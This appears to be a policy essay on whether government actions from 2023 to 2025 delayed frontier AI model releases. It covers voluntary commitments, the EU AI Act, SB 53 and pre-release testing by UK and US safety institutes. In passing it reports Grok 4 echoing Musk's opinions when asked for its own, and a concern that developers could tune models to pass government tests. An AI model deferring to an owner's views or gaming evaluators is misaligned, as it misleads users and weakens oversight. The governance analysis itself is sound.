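# Did Government Actions of 2023–2025 Limit When Frontier AI Models Were Released?

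## What would count as a binding limit on a release date

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available when it is released. These models run the best-known chatbots and coding assistants, and only a few companies can afford to build them, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, hardly any law dealt specifically with such models, and in most countries a company could put one on sale on the day it chose. Governments took up the matter in 2023, when OpenAI was itself openly calling for licences for powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules from a Washington think tank. By the end of 2025, American and European governments had obtained promises from companies, issued reporting orders, set up testing institutes and passed laws. The question is whether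 any of these actions made a frontier model come out later, or on other terms, than its developer would have chosen.

Governments care about release because many of the possible harms are hard to undo afterwards. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by 24 researchers from AI companies, universities and think tanks, gave three reasons for regulating frontier AI models. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, and a developer may not notice them. It is also difficult to keep people from misusing a model once it is in wide use, and to stop its capabilities from spreading. Spread is hardest to stop when a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) can be downloaded, because nobody can recall the copies.

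### Which models are at the frontier

Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier models as highly capable models, trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, that could have capabilities posing severe risks to public safety. They chose "could" because most of the precautions they proposed come before anyone knows what a model can do. They also conceded that the definition was too imprecise for a regulation.

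Legislators needed a countable measure and mostly chose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with at least 10²⁵ operations matches the most advanced ones, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, and the Commission can add smaller models by decision.

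Compute is a rough proxy for capability. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point to o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from September 2024 that uses extra computation to reason before it answers. It could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations that California legislators had proposed that year. A fixed threshold also starts to cover models well behind the best ones as computing gets cheaper. So before asking whether a rule delayed a model's release, one has to check that the rule covered the model.

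### One model, several release dates

"Release" needs an even more careful definition. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts access to a model into six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted (an app or website on the developer's own servers), API (a programming interface through which other companies' software calls the model), downloadable, and fully open, with the training data and code included. Developers move between levels. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019. It opened an API for its image generator DALL·E 2 seven months after the hosted version. Stability AI planned to host Stable Diffusion, another image generator, before allowing downloads, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

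Release dates also differ by region. In autumn 2024 OpenAI launched ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode in the United Kingdom but not in the EU, as Euronews (2024) reported. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study of launch dates by the AI governance research institute GovAI, reports that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus reached web users in Europe 71 days after those in the United States, although developers in both places got the API on the same day. Claude 3 Opus was therefore late in Europe for people who wanted to chat with it, but not for companies building software on it.

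Here, release means the first time a model is open to the general public or to paying developers, through an app, an API or downloadable weights. By this definition, Claude 3 Opus came out in the EU on time even though its web app came out late there, so any claim about a delay has to be specific to a channel and region. A preview for a few chosen organisations is not a release. This distinction matters more than it used to because in 2026 several developers gave their strongest cybersecurity models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos, only to selected users.

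Legal definitions of release differ. Duties under the EU's AI Act begin when a company first makes a model available on the EU market. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines give nine examples, including offering the model through an API, a download, a chatbot or a phone app. Purely internal use also counts if it is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights. Under California's SB 53, a developer "deploys" a model by making it available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Giving a model to government testers is therefore not deployment in California, but a preview for selected customers who use the model in their work may well be, even if it happens weeks or months before public release.

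### Four tests

Whether a government action limited a release comes down to four questions.

1. Legal force: was the action in force, with legal effect, on the day of the launch?
2. Trigger: did its duty attach to release, and not to training the model or to the developer's conduct afterwards?
3. Sanction: could anyone hold the model back, or punish the company for launching it?
4. Effect: did a launch date, or the terms of a launch, in fact change?

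An action is a binding limit if it meets the tests of legal force, trigger and sanction. That means it is a rule or order in force that can lawfully hold back a release or make it depend on a condition, with a consequence for disobeying. "Binding" has its legal meaning here, so a limit can bind a company without changing what the company does. Economists call a constraint binding only when it changes somebody's behavior.

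Legal force comes in stages. A bill can pass a legislature and never become law. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, the stricter predecessor of SB 53, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), a law firm's note. A law can also apply before anybody can enforce it. Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's power to fine them for breaches began a year later, and models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A provider that launched a model in October 2025 therefore had legal duties, but the Commission could not yet fine it for breaching them.

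The trigger test should be applied to each duty in a law separately. The AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks once a model reaches the compute threshold, or once it is clear that it will, so training triggers this duty. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, a duty that usually arises long after launch. Neither duty depends on the release date, though both laws also contain duties that do. A training rule might still delay a launch indirectly by slowing training, but this needs evidence.

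The strongest sanction is prior approval, a rule under which a model may not be released until an authority approves it. Anderljung and colleagues discussed it in 2023 as a licence to deploy, and *Certified Safe* (2024) set out a full scheme. In that scheme, a developer and a regulator first agree on a plan for safe training. While the model trains, the regulator specifies what would make it ready for deployment, and the developer plans experiments to show that it is ready. The model may be deployed only after a positive decision, only in a specified environment, and under continued monitoring.

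With a stop order, an authority requires a company to suspend or withdraw a service that it has launched or is about to launch. The company needs no permission beforehand, but it can lose the service very quickly. A penalty after the fact is weaker than either a stop order or a requirement to get permission first. A fine is still a sanction, but a company may launch anyway if it expects to earn more from an early launch than the fine would cost.

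Effect is the hardest to establish, because nobody can observe when a model would have launched without the rule. GovAI compared the EU and UK dates of 375 model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026 with the US dates. It found 68 cases in which a model came late or not at all, and tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation. This is about as good as public evidence gets for European rules, but it is nearly useless for American ones, because if a White House order had delayed a model everywhere by a month, the dates in all three places would still match. Detecting such a delay takes other evidence, such as an announced date that slipped, a published order, or a developer's account of why it waited.

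Developers' explanations for delays warrant some suspicion. Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, notes that global technology companies increasingly name EU regulation as the main reason for late launches there. They may be right, but a company that dislikes a rule also gains from blaming it, and experts told Euronews in 2024 that holding products back could be a way to pressure EU policymakers. A stated reason is stronger evidence when the company had nothing to gain by giving it, or when a regulator confirms it.

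### Delay, condition and pressure

A government action can delay a release, meaning that the release happens later than it would have without the action. It can also impose a release condition, which is something a developer must do before or at release, whether or not it delays the release. Publishing a safety report is a release condition, but it causes no delay if the company had the report ready anyway. Prior approval is a release condition that will usually cause a delay as well, unless the authority decides before the company is ready to launch.

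Companies may also feel a limit that no law imposes. The clearest example is the White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which came after the period. In it, President Donald Trump set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers may give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before those models go to other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out reading it as a mandatory licence. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, still suggested that developers consider whether to allow for the 30 days in their release timelines. Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* went further and expected that taking part might prove close to mandatory in practice, because staying out could harm a company's reputation and risk national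 security scrutiny. If a company does add 30 days to its schedule for such reasons, the order has influenced the release date without setting a binding limit on it.

### Two invented cases

Suppose a law requires every developer to file a four-page form with a ministry on the day it launches a frontier model, or pay a fine. This is a binding limit, though a slight one, because the law is in force, the duty attaches to release, and launching without the form carries a penalty. But the ministry does not have to read the form before the launch and cannot refuse it, so the company can complete it the evening before and launch as planned. The law adds a condition to the release without delaying it.

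But the answer depends on what the form requires. If it requires results from a six-week weapons-related test that the company would not otherwise have run, the launch could slip by up to six weeks, even though no official had the power to forbid it.

Now take a rule that looks much tougher. A developer must notify an agency and then wait 30 days before it may launch. A company finishes its model on 1 March and notifies the agency the same day, but it had always planned to test the model until 31 March. If the company is otherwise free to launch on its planned date, the delay is

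delay = max(0, notice date + 30 days − planned launch date)

which here is zero. The rule has legal force, the right trigger and a strong sanction, and the model comes out on exactly the day it would have come out anyway. Had the company planned only ten days of testing, for a launch on 11 March, the same rule would have cost it 20 days.

Even if the rule doesn't delay the planned launch, it can still restrict the company. If a competitor launches on 10 March, the company must keep to its own plan, whereas without the rule it could cut testing short and respond within days. Or tests might uncover a fault, and the company might have a corrected model ready on 21 March. If the law requires a new notice for a changed model, the earliest launch moves from 31 March to 20 April. A company that knows it must wait 30 days will also tend to schedule 30 days of testing, and can later say truthfully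 that it had planned them all along. In all these cases, an outsider sees a month between notice and launch. Only the company's plans from before the rule could show whether the government caused that wait.

### The actions by date

The list includes the cases from data protection law, from China and from the United States in 2026 that serve as comparisons.

- 30 March 2023: Italy's data protection authority issues an order against OpenAI over ChatGPT.
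- 21 July 2023: Seven AI companies make voluntary commitments to the White House.
- 15 August 2023: China's interim measures for generative AI services take effect.
- 30 October 2023: President Joe Biden signs the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023).
- 1–2 November 2023: Governments and AI companies meet at Bletchley Park in England, and Britain and the United States announce AI Safety Institutes.
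- 21 May 2024: AI companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit.
- 1 August 2024: The EU AI Act enters into force.
- 29 August 2024: The US AI Safety Institute announces testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.
- 29 September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoes SB 1047.
- 20 January 2025: President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- 2 August 2025: The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin to apply.
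- 29 September 2025: Governor Newsom signs SB 53.
- December 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signs the RAISE Act, a state law on frontier models.
- 1 January 2026: SB 53 takes effect.
- 2 June 2026: President Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
- 12 June 2026: The US government issues an export control directive on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.
- 2 August 2026: The European Commission's power to enforce the general-purpose model duties begins.

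## Company promises: the White House and Seoul commitments

The first American action came on 21 July 2023, when the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Ten months later, sixteen companies made a second set of commitments to the British and South Korean governments at a summit in Seoul.

Here, a promise to a government is a company's public statement to officials that it will do something no law requires. Companies can refuse to sign, and breaking such a promise is not in itself illegal. No authority can rule on what the promise means or whether the company kept it, or hold back a model because of it. These promises therefore fail the tests of legal force and sanction, so they cannot be binding limits. They could still have worked as pressure if a company postponed or changed a launch to keep its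 word.

### What the companies promised the White House

Two of the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) relate to model releases. In one, the companies promised red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make a model do harm or break its safeguards, "for all major public releases of new models within scope". Outside experts would do some of this testing. Testers would check whether a model makes biological, chemical or radiological weapons easier to build, whether it can exploit software flaws, control physical systems or copy itself, and whether it discriminates.

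In the other commitment, the companies promised to publish a report on every significant new public model release within scope. Each report should cover the safety evaluations, the model's limitations, its effects on society and the results of adversarial tests of its "fitness for deployment". Developers usually call such a report a system card or model card.

The numbered commitments set no date for the tests or the report. The preamble does include a duty to make sure products are safe before releasing them to the public, and it makes little sense to test a model's fitness for deployment after deploying it. *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023), from the law firm WilmerHale, noted that the companies had not agreed on a common series of tests, or on how often and in how much detail they would report. Fortune (2023) noted on the day of the announcement that the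 commitments named nobody to audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

The companies also did not promise to hold back a model that did badly in its tests. A company could find a serious danger, describe it in the report and launch the model anyway without breaking either commitment, though the launch would be hard to reconcile with the preamble.

The scope was also narrow. Where the commitments mention particular models, they apply only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the text lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of models already on the market. The companies therefore promised no tests or reports on anything they were selling in July 2023. Some of those models already had worrying abilities. Three days after the announcement, the Washington think tank CNAS (2023) pointed out that researchers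 had shown a system running on GPT-4 could plan and carry out complex experiments, including some that involved making chemical weapons.

The word "current" leaves unclear which later models the commitments covered. If it means July 2023, they cover any model that outperforms GPT-4 and its rivals from that time, which includes nearly every flagship model released since. If it means the day of each launch, they cover only models that outperform everything else on sale that day.

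Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, from March 2025, falls within scope on either reading, because Google advertised it as leading common benchmarks by meaningful margins. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, judged it almost certainly in scope. GPT-4.5 easily clears the fixed bar, but it is unclear whether it clears the moving one. OpenAI (2025) called it its "largest and most knowledgeable model yet" but contrasted it with its own reasoning models, which were strong in science and mathematics. The signatories did not specify how to decide which model is "overall more powerful" when one knows more and another reasons better.

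In September 2023 Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed a revised version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), which applies to models more powerful than the signatory's own best model. A company whose best model was well short of GPT-4 therefore had to test and report on each new model that surpassed its previous best, whereas the July wording would have let it release a series of such improvements without doing either. The revision was looser in another respect, since signatories had to attend to the listed dangers only where these were relevant to the model's capabilities and use.

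Both versions are also vague about when the commitments expire. The companies "intend" to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force. The White House (2023) called the commitments a bridge to government action, but nobody specified which country's regulations would count. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that President Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 in January 2025 did not undo them. A signatory could now argue that the EU's AI Act or California's SB 53 has ended them, and no one has the authority to settle the argument.

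### How well the companies did by the end of 2024

Wang and colleagues also made the first comprehensive attempt to check whether the companies had kept their promises. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the commitments' wording, and applied them to all 16 signatories (Apple had joined in July 2024). A company earned a point if its own public documents from before the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

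The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%.

The scores for the two commitments that bear on release are more informative than the overall average. The companies averaged 35% on red-teaming, and only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for all the listed risks. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps to market them, but only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) earned the point for reporting safety evaluations. Watermarking raised the overall average. Its mean score was 92%, partly because companies that made no audio or image models got those points automatically.

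Wang and colleagues acknowledge that public documents are an imperfect measure of compliance. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never agreed to publish proof of what they did. Some have good reasons not to, for instance when the proof would describe how they guard their model weights. A company may therefore miss a point because it broke a promise or because it kept the promise without publishing proof.

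A point earned also doesn't prove that the commitments changed a company's behavior, because the company may have been doing the same thing before anyone asked. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's business practices better. If so, the promises described what the leading developers were already doing more than they changed it.

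The study's 30 indicators also don't measure when a company published its report. A company that published its system card months after a launch would get the same point as one that published it on the day.

### The Seoul pledge not to deploy

The Seoul commitments of 21 May 2024 went further than the White House commitments, at least on paper. The signatories included most of the leading American developers, this time with xAI, as well as Mistral AI of France, Zhipu of China, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. The text, available in full in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), repeats most of the White House list as best practice, including red-teaming and public reports. It applies to models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones, so it covers a model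 that only equals the leader.

The Seoul commitments added a condition for release. Each company would publish a safety framework stating which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a danger threshold. It would deploy a model only if it assessed that the remaining risk would stay below its own thresholds. If no safeguards could achieve that, the signatories "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". A company that kept this pledge could be unable to release a finished model. Neither the July nor the September White House text contains a similar condition.

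The commitment's effect then depends on the thresholds, which each company sets for itself. The company should set them "with input from trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", but it does not need anyone's agreement. It also judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. The governments in Seoul set no thresholds themselves, but 27 nations agreed to work together on shared ones, according to the UK government.

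The Seoul text also lets a company change its approach later, as long as it explains the change publicly. OpenAI changed its release rule in April 2025, when it updated its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. Until then it had said that it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk", as Fortune (2025) reported. Some experts praised the new version's clearer risk categories, while others, including the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, voiced concerns. The new rule may well be better, but OpenAI needed no government's consent under the Seoul text to change which models it would refuse to release. A company also decides for itself whether to hold back a launch under its framework, and one cannot assume that it would have decided differently without the summit.

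The signatories were to publish their frameworks by the next AI summit, in France in February 2025. A month later, METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks and mentioned similar documents from IBM and Samsung. Two of the twelve, Magic and Nvidia, were not among the original sixteen signatories. The other ten were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI, whose framework was still a draft at the deadline. That leaves four original signatories without a framework or similar document: Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, includes the same four among the companies that signed but did not publish, along with two later signatories, 01.AI and Minimax. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025),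 from December of that year, still listed twelve companies with frameworks.

METR counted documents, while The Midas Project, a watchdog group, checked them against the wording of the promise and reached a harsher judgment. In a press release published by Journal of Cyber Policy as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), the group reported that most signatories had failed to meet every part of their promise, and it named Meta, xAI and Mistral. The signatories had agreed on no consequence for a late, thin or missing framework, and a company without one had not promised to pause model releases until it had written one.

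### Launches without a safety report

In 2025 several developers released major models before publishing a system card, or without publishing one. These cases are a better test of the promises than any score, because each company could have kept its promise, as ordinarily understood, by delaying the release.

The best-documented case is Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released it on 25 March 2025 with no system card, and within days opened it to all its hundreds of millions of free users. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was coming. The next day Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, said that the release was "experimental" and that Google wanted feedback from users first and would publish the card with the production version. Google published a short card 22 days after the launch, according to TIME. On 28 April it published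 detailed results in a 17-page document, which described significant but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking.

On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians from several parties accused Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, of breaking the Seoul commitments. The campaign group behind their letter, PauseAI UK, published it as *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025). The signatories argued that a model is deployed once anyone on the internet can use it, whatever its maker calls it. They asked Google to adopt that definition, publish a timetable for its safety reports, and say which government bodies and outside groups test each model and when.

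Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that its models undergo rigorous checks, "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Google also told TIME that UK AISI, the British government's testing institute, had received the model only after the launch.

The parliamentarians are right about the word "experimental". Hundreds of millions of people could use the model, which makes it a release by any ordinary standard. Google has a better defence for the lateness of its report than its critics allowed, because neither the White House text nor the Seoul text sets a date for publishing one. In their letter, the parliamentarians asked for a definition and a timetable, terms that the governments had originally failed to obtain.

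Google's silence about who had tested the model is harder to defend. Paragraph VIII of the Seoul text commits companies to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders take part in assessing risks. Nolan and Kahn asked Google in April whether it had submitted the model to the British or American institute and got no answer. Google told TIME only in August that it had shared the model with the British institute and three outside firms.

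The British government, which had announced the commitments, did not rule on whether Google had complied. The minister Feryal Clark was asked in Parliament what assessment the government had made, and answered on 7 July 2025 that it expected all signatories to stand by their agreements. In the same answer, which is in Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), she mentioned continuing discussions between the testing institute and developers and welcomed Google's latest framework, but gave no view on Google's compliance.

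OpenAI's record that spring was mixed. In February 2025 it released its Deep Research tool and published the safety report 22 days later, saying it had tested the tool rigorously before release. It dated the GPT-4.5 system card 27 February and presented it as part of the release. OpenAI could evidently publish on time, but it did not treat publication as a condition of release.

OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1. Nolan reported that OpenAI's reason was that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", since the company's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks. When GPT-4.1 came to ChatGPT, OpenAI's safety head, Johannes Heidecke, added that the model brought no new ways of interacting with it and "doesn't surpass o3 in intelligence", according to McKay's *OpenAI Brings GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT*. At the same time, OpenAI opened a website with safety results for its models.

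This defence works under the Seoul definition, which covers only models that match the most advanced ones. Under the White House text, it works only if the threshold rises as more advanced models are released. If the threshold stayed at GPT-4, OpenAI almost certainly owed a report, because it promoted GPT-4.1 as substantially better at web coding than GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4. Nobody else could decide which reading applied, so OpenAI could choose the one that suited it.

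xAI had less room for such an argument. It launched Grok 4 in July 2025 as its latest frontier model and published no system card with it, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported. xAI had not signed the White House commitments, but it had signed the Seoul ones, which include public reporting. The company did not answer Fortune's questions. Dan Hendrycks, an outside safety adviser to xAI, denied that it had done no safety testing and said that it had run evaluations of dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Soon after the launch xAI itself acknowledged one unwelcome habit: when users asked the model for its opinion, it sometimes searched for what Musk had said on the subject. xAI then adjusted the model's instructions.

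Not every complaint was about timing. Meta did issue a card for Llama 4, and critics objected that it was too short.

Google and OpenAI were bound only by a promise, and both launched before publishing their system cards. The gaps give a rough idea of how long a legal requirement might have delayed the launches. If a law had required a system card on the day of release, Google would have had to write the Gemini card faster or launch up to 22 days later, and OpenAI would have faced the same choice with Deep Research.

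### Could consumer-protection law enforce a promise?

The promises might be enforceable under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, has in the past treated a company's failure to keep certain public promises as a violation. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argued in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) that a company that breaks its AI commitments might face the same charge. The argument is stronger for a company that repeats the promises to its customers, and OpenAI posted the full White House list on its website.

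Another firm, Proskauer (2023), described the risk more narrowly, saying the FTC might investigate a company that falsely claimed to have kept the commitments.

In July 2023, both firms described FTC enforcement as a possibility, and neither cited a case in which the FTC had enforced a promise about AI safety. Nolan's articles and TIME's account of the 2025 disputes do not mention any FTC action over Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 or Grok 4. This is only weak evidence that the agency did nothing, because an investigation can stay confidential for a long time.

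A case would be hard to win in any event. The FTC would have to establish what the company had promised, and the commitments are so loosely worded that Wang and colleagues' two scorers disagreed at first on about a quarter of their judgements, despite trying to apply the same criteria. A company could reply that the commitments did not cover its model, that it had promised no date for the report, or that it had only stated an intention.

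Even a successful case would come too late to affect the launch, because the violation both firms describe is a promise already broken or a false statement already made. It would also penalize the developer for what it said, not for releasing the model. A developer that launched without a safety report would not be liable under this theory if it had never promised one, so strict enforcement would give companies a reason to promise less.

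## Government testing before release: Bletchley and what followed

The companies that made the White House and Seoul promises judged for themselves whether a model was fit to launch. In November 2023 the British and American governments each announced an AI Safety Institute (UK AISI and US AISI) to add outside testing. The institutes would test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, ideally before public release.

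Government testers had no veto over releases. A developer gave them early access to a model, they looked for dangers and told the developer what they found, and the developer decided whether and when to launch. A veto would have made this procedure prior approval, but UK AISI never claimed to have one. Its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) described the institute as a "secondary check" and "not a regulator", and said it was "ultimately not responsible for release decisions" by the developers whose systems it tested. Nor did the institute aim to declare any system "safe". The British government had already taken this position when it announced the institute, in a passage quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons in its news item *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*.

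Such testing cannot be a binding limit, because nobody can block a model's release over a bad result. It could still delay a launch if the company chose to wait for the testers to finish, or felt it had to fix a problem they found.

### What the companies agreed to at Bletchley

On 2 November 2023, the second day of the Bletchley Park summit, leaders of ten countries and the EU discussed testing with the main AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a short statement by the chair, records that the participants recognised the importance of working together to test the next generation of models. They also acknowledged that new models should be rigorously assessed before and after deployment, that developers have a responsibility to test them, and that governments have an increasing role in ensuring that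 outsiders test them too.

In the statement, no company commits to handing over a model. The statement also doesn't specify which models governments would test, how long testing would last, or what would happen after a bad result. Governments were to arrange testing of models "developed within their countries", so for most of these companies the US government would be responsible, not Britain's.

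Ministers described a firmer arrangement. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) announced a "landmark agreement" to test new models before release and welcomed the companies' agreement to deepen Britain's "privileged access" to their models. In a UK government press release the same day, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, he called the agreement "historic" and said that companies should not be left to "mark their own homework". A week later, in a statement recorded in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the government told MPs that it welcomed companies' "commitments" to work with the institute "to allow for pre-deployment testing".

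UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) noted that it was unclear whether the plan was voluntary or binding. Pinsent Masons went well beyond the chair's statement, describing a testing "regime" under which officials would examine models to make sure they caused no harm.

The promise probably predates Bletchley by several months, though. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street in May 2023, and each agreed to give his government access to their latest models before release. In June he announced that the three companies would give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". But "priority" access does not have to come before a launch, and Meta and Microsoft were not at the May meeting.

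Officials were still working out what the phrase meant after Sunak had announced it. TIME reports that the government first asked for the models' weights, which would have allowed deeper tests. The companies refused to hand over their most valuable property, and the government dropped the request once it became clear that testers could do what they wanted through a chat interface. There was still a worry that a company could watch the tests on its own servers and adjust its model to pass them. As a compromise, the companies kept no logs of the institute's tests and did not ask individual testers to identify themselves, and the testers typed in no classified information. They might ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one, reasoning that a model able to give detailed help with one could do so with the other.

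Most likely, several companies did promise access in conversation, and nobody wrote down terms precise enough to break. Critics who later accused the companies of breaking promises made at Bletchley were relying on the ministers' version of events, as the chair's statement contained little that the companies could have gone back on.

### Which companies gave access

In spring 2024 Politico reported that the arrangement was failing. According to a summary in the AI Safety Newsletter, only Google DeepMind had given UK AISI a model before its release, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic had released Claude 3, which the newsletter called the most powerful language model then available to the public, without giving the institute time to test it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

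There is some evidence on the other side. In *AI Safety Institute*, a progress report from 5 February, the institute's chair wrote that his staff had "started pre-deployment testing on models from leading AI companies" (Hogarth, 2024). The trade body techUK's summary of the report gave Anthropic and Google DeepMind as examples. If that is right, Politico was wrong about Anthropic, or at least about some Anthropic model other than Claude 3. But techUK's list deserves little weight, because the report itself does not name the companies tested.

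TIME later reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that the institute had tested Google's Gemini Ultra before its launch. Two of them said the test had found no significant new risks. TIME presented the testing as news, although Digital Watch's *Major tech companies urging UK to expedite AI safety tests* had already mentioned tests of the unreleased Gemini Ultra in February 2024. The disclosure shows that pre-release testing was happening. It does not contradict Politico, which had made an exception for Google DeepMind.

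Outsiders could not settle the matter at the time because the institute kept its work confidential. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reported that in May 2024 the institute would not say which companies' models it had tested. By January 2025 it had tested 16 models, according to TIME, at least three of them before launch: Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On this evidence, Politico's account was broadly right for spring 2024, and access improved afterwards.

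Testing remained optional even then. Google shared Gemini 2.5 Pro for testing only after launching it in March 2025. In September 2025, Hersey (2025) still wrote in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* that no rulebook required developers to share their models for evaluation. The launches of Claude 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are better evidence about release dates than the disputed promise, because both companies skipped or postponed the test and launched anyway.

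### How long would a company have to wait?

In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that the cooperating companies had asked the British government how long the tests would take and what would happen if the institute found a fault (Gale, 2024, *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'*). People close to the companies urged the institute to speed up. They also pointed out that the companies had no legal duty to change or delay a product because of the tests.

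A government spokesperson replied that the institute would share its findings "as appropriate". If it found risks, the spokesperson said of the companies, "we would expect them to take any relevant action ahead of launching". This seems to be as close as any British official came in this period to stating a release condition, but it was not one, because a company could ignore the expectation without consequence.

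The request to hurry suggests that at least some companies thought a slow test might delay a launch, since the institute's speed would not have mattered to them if they had planned to ignore it altogether.

The institute later gave an answer on timing in UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a blog post that sorts its tests into three tiers:

- Light tests are mostly automated. They take a few days to run, and one to two weeks with quality checks and a written report.
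- Standard tests add manual work, such as new ways of attacking the model and some probing by experts, and take one to two weeks.
- Elevated tests, with full expert red-teaming and sometimes trials on human volunteers, can take several weeks.

A worrying result in one tier triggers the next, so a model that raised concerns at each stage could be in testing for well over a month. If the developer waited for the final report, the delay to the launch would depend on how much of its own testing it had planned for those weeks.

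The testers seem to have adapted to the launch dates. UK AISI said that delivering rigorous tests "to tight timelines, particularly pre-deployment" was a key challenge, and it designed the tiers partly to cope with this. It would have had less need for them if it could have made companies wait.

### The American agreements of August 2024

The US institute began with far less money than its British counterpart, whose £100 million in public funding was around ten times the American budget, according to TIME. But most frontier developers are American companies, and on 29 August 2024 US AISI announced written agreements with two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic.

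Each company signed a memorandum of understanding that set up a framework for the institute to receive its major new models, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, published by NIST. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the federal agency that housed the institute. ANSI's *Supporting AI Safety, U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements* (2024) reported that the institute would have access to the models both "prior to and following their public release". The institute and the companies would also research together how to measure and reduce risks, and US AISI planned to work with UK AISI to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements, according to Tech Monitor.

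This arrangement was clearer than Bletchley's because it named the parties and explicitly covered access before release. But giving testers access to a model does not mean waiting for their approval to release it, and both companies have described the work as voluntary.

### Two joint tests

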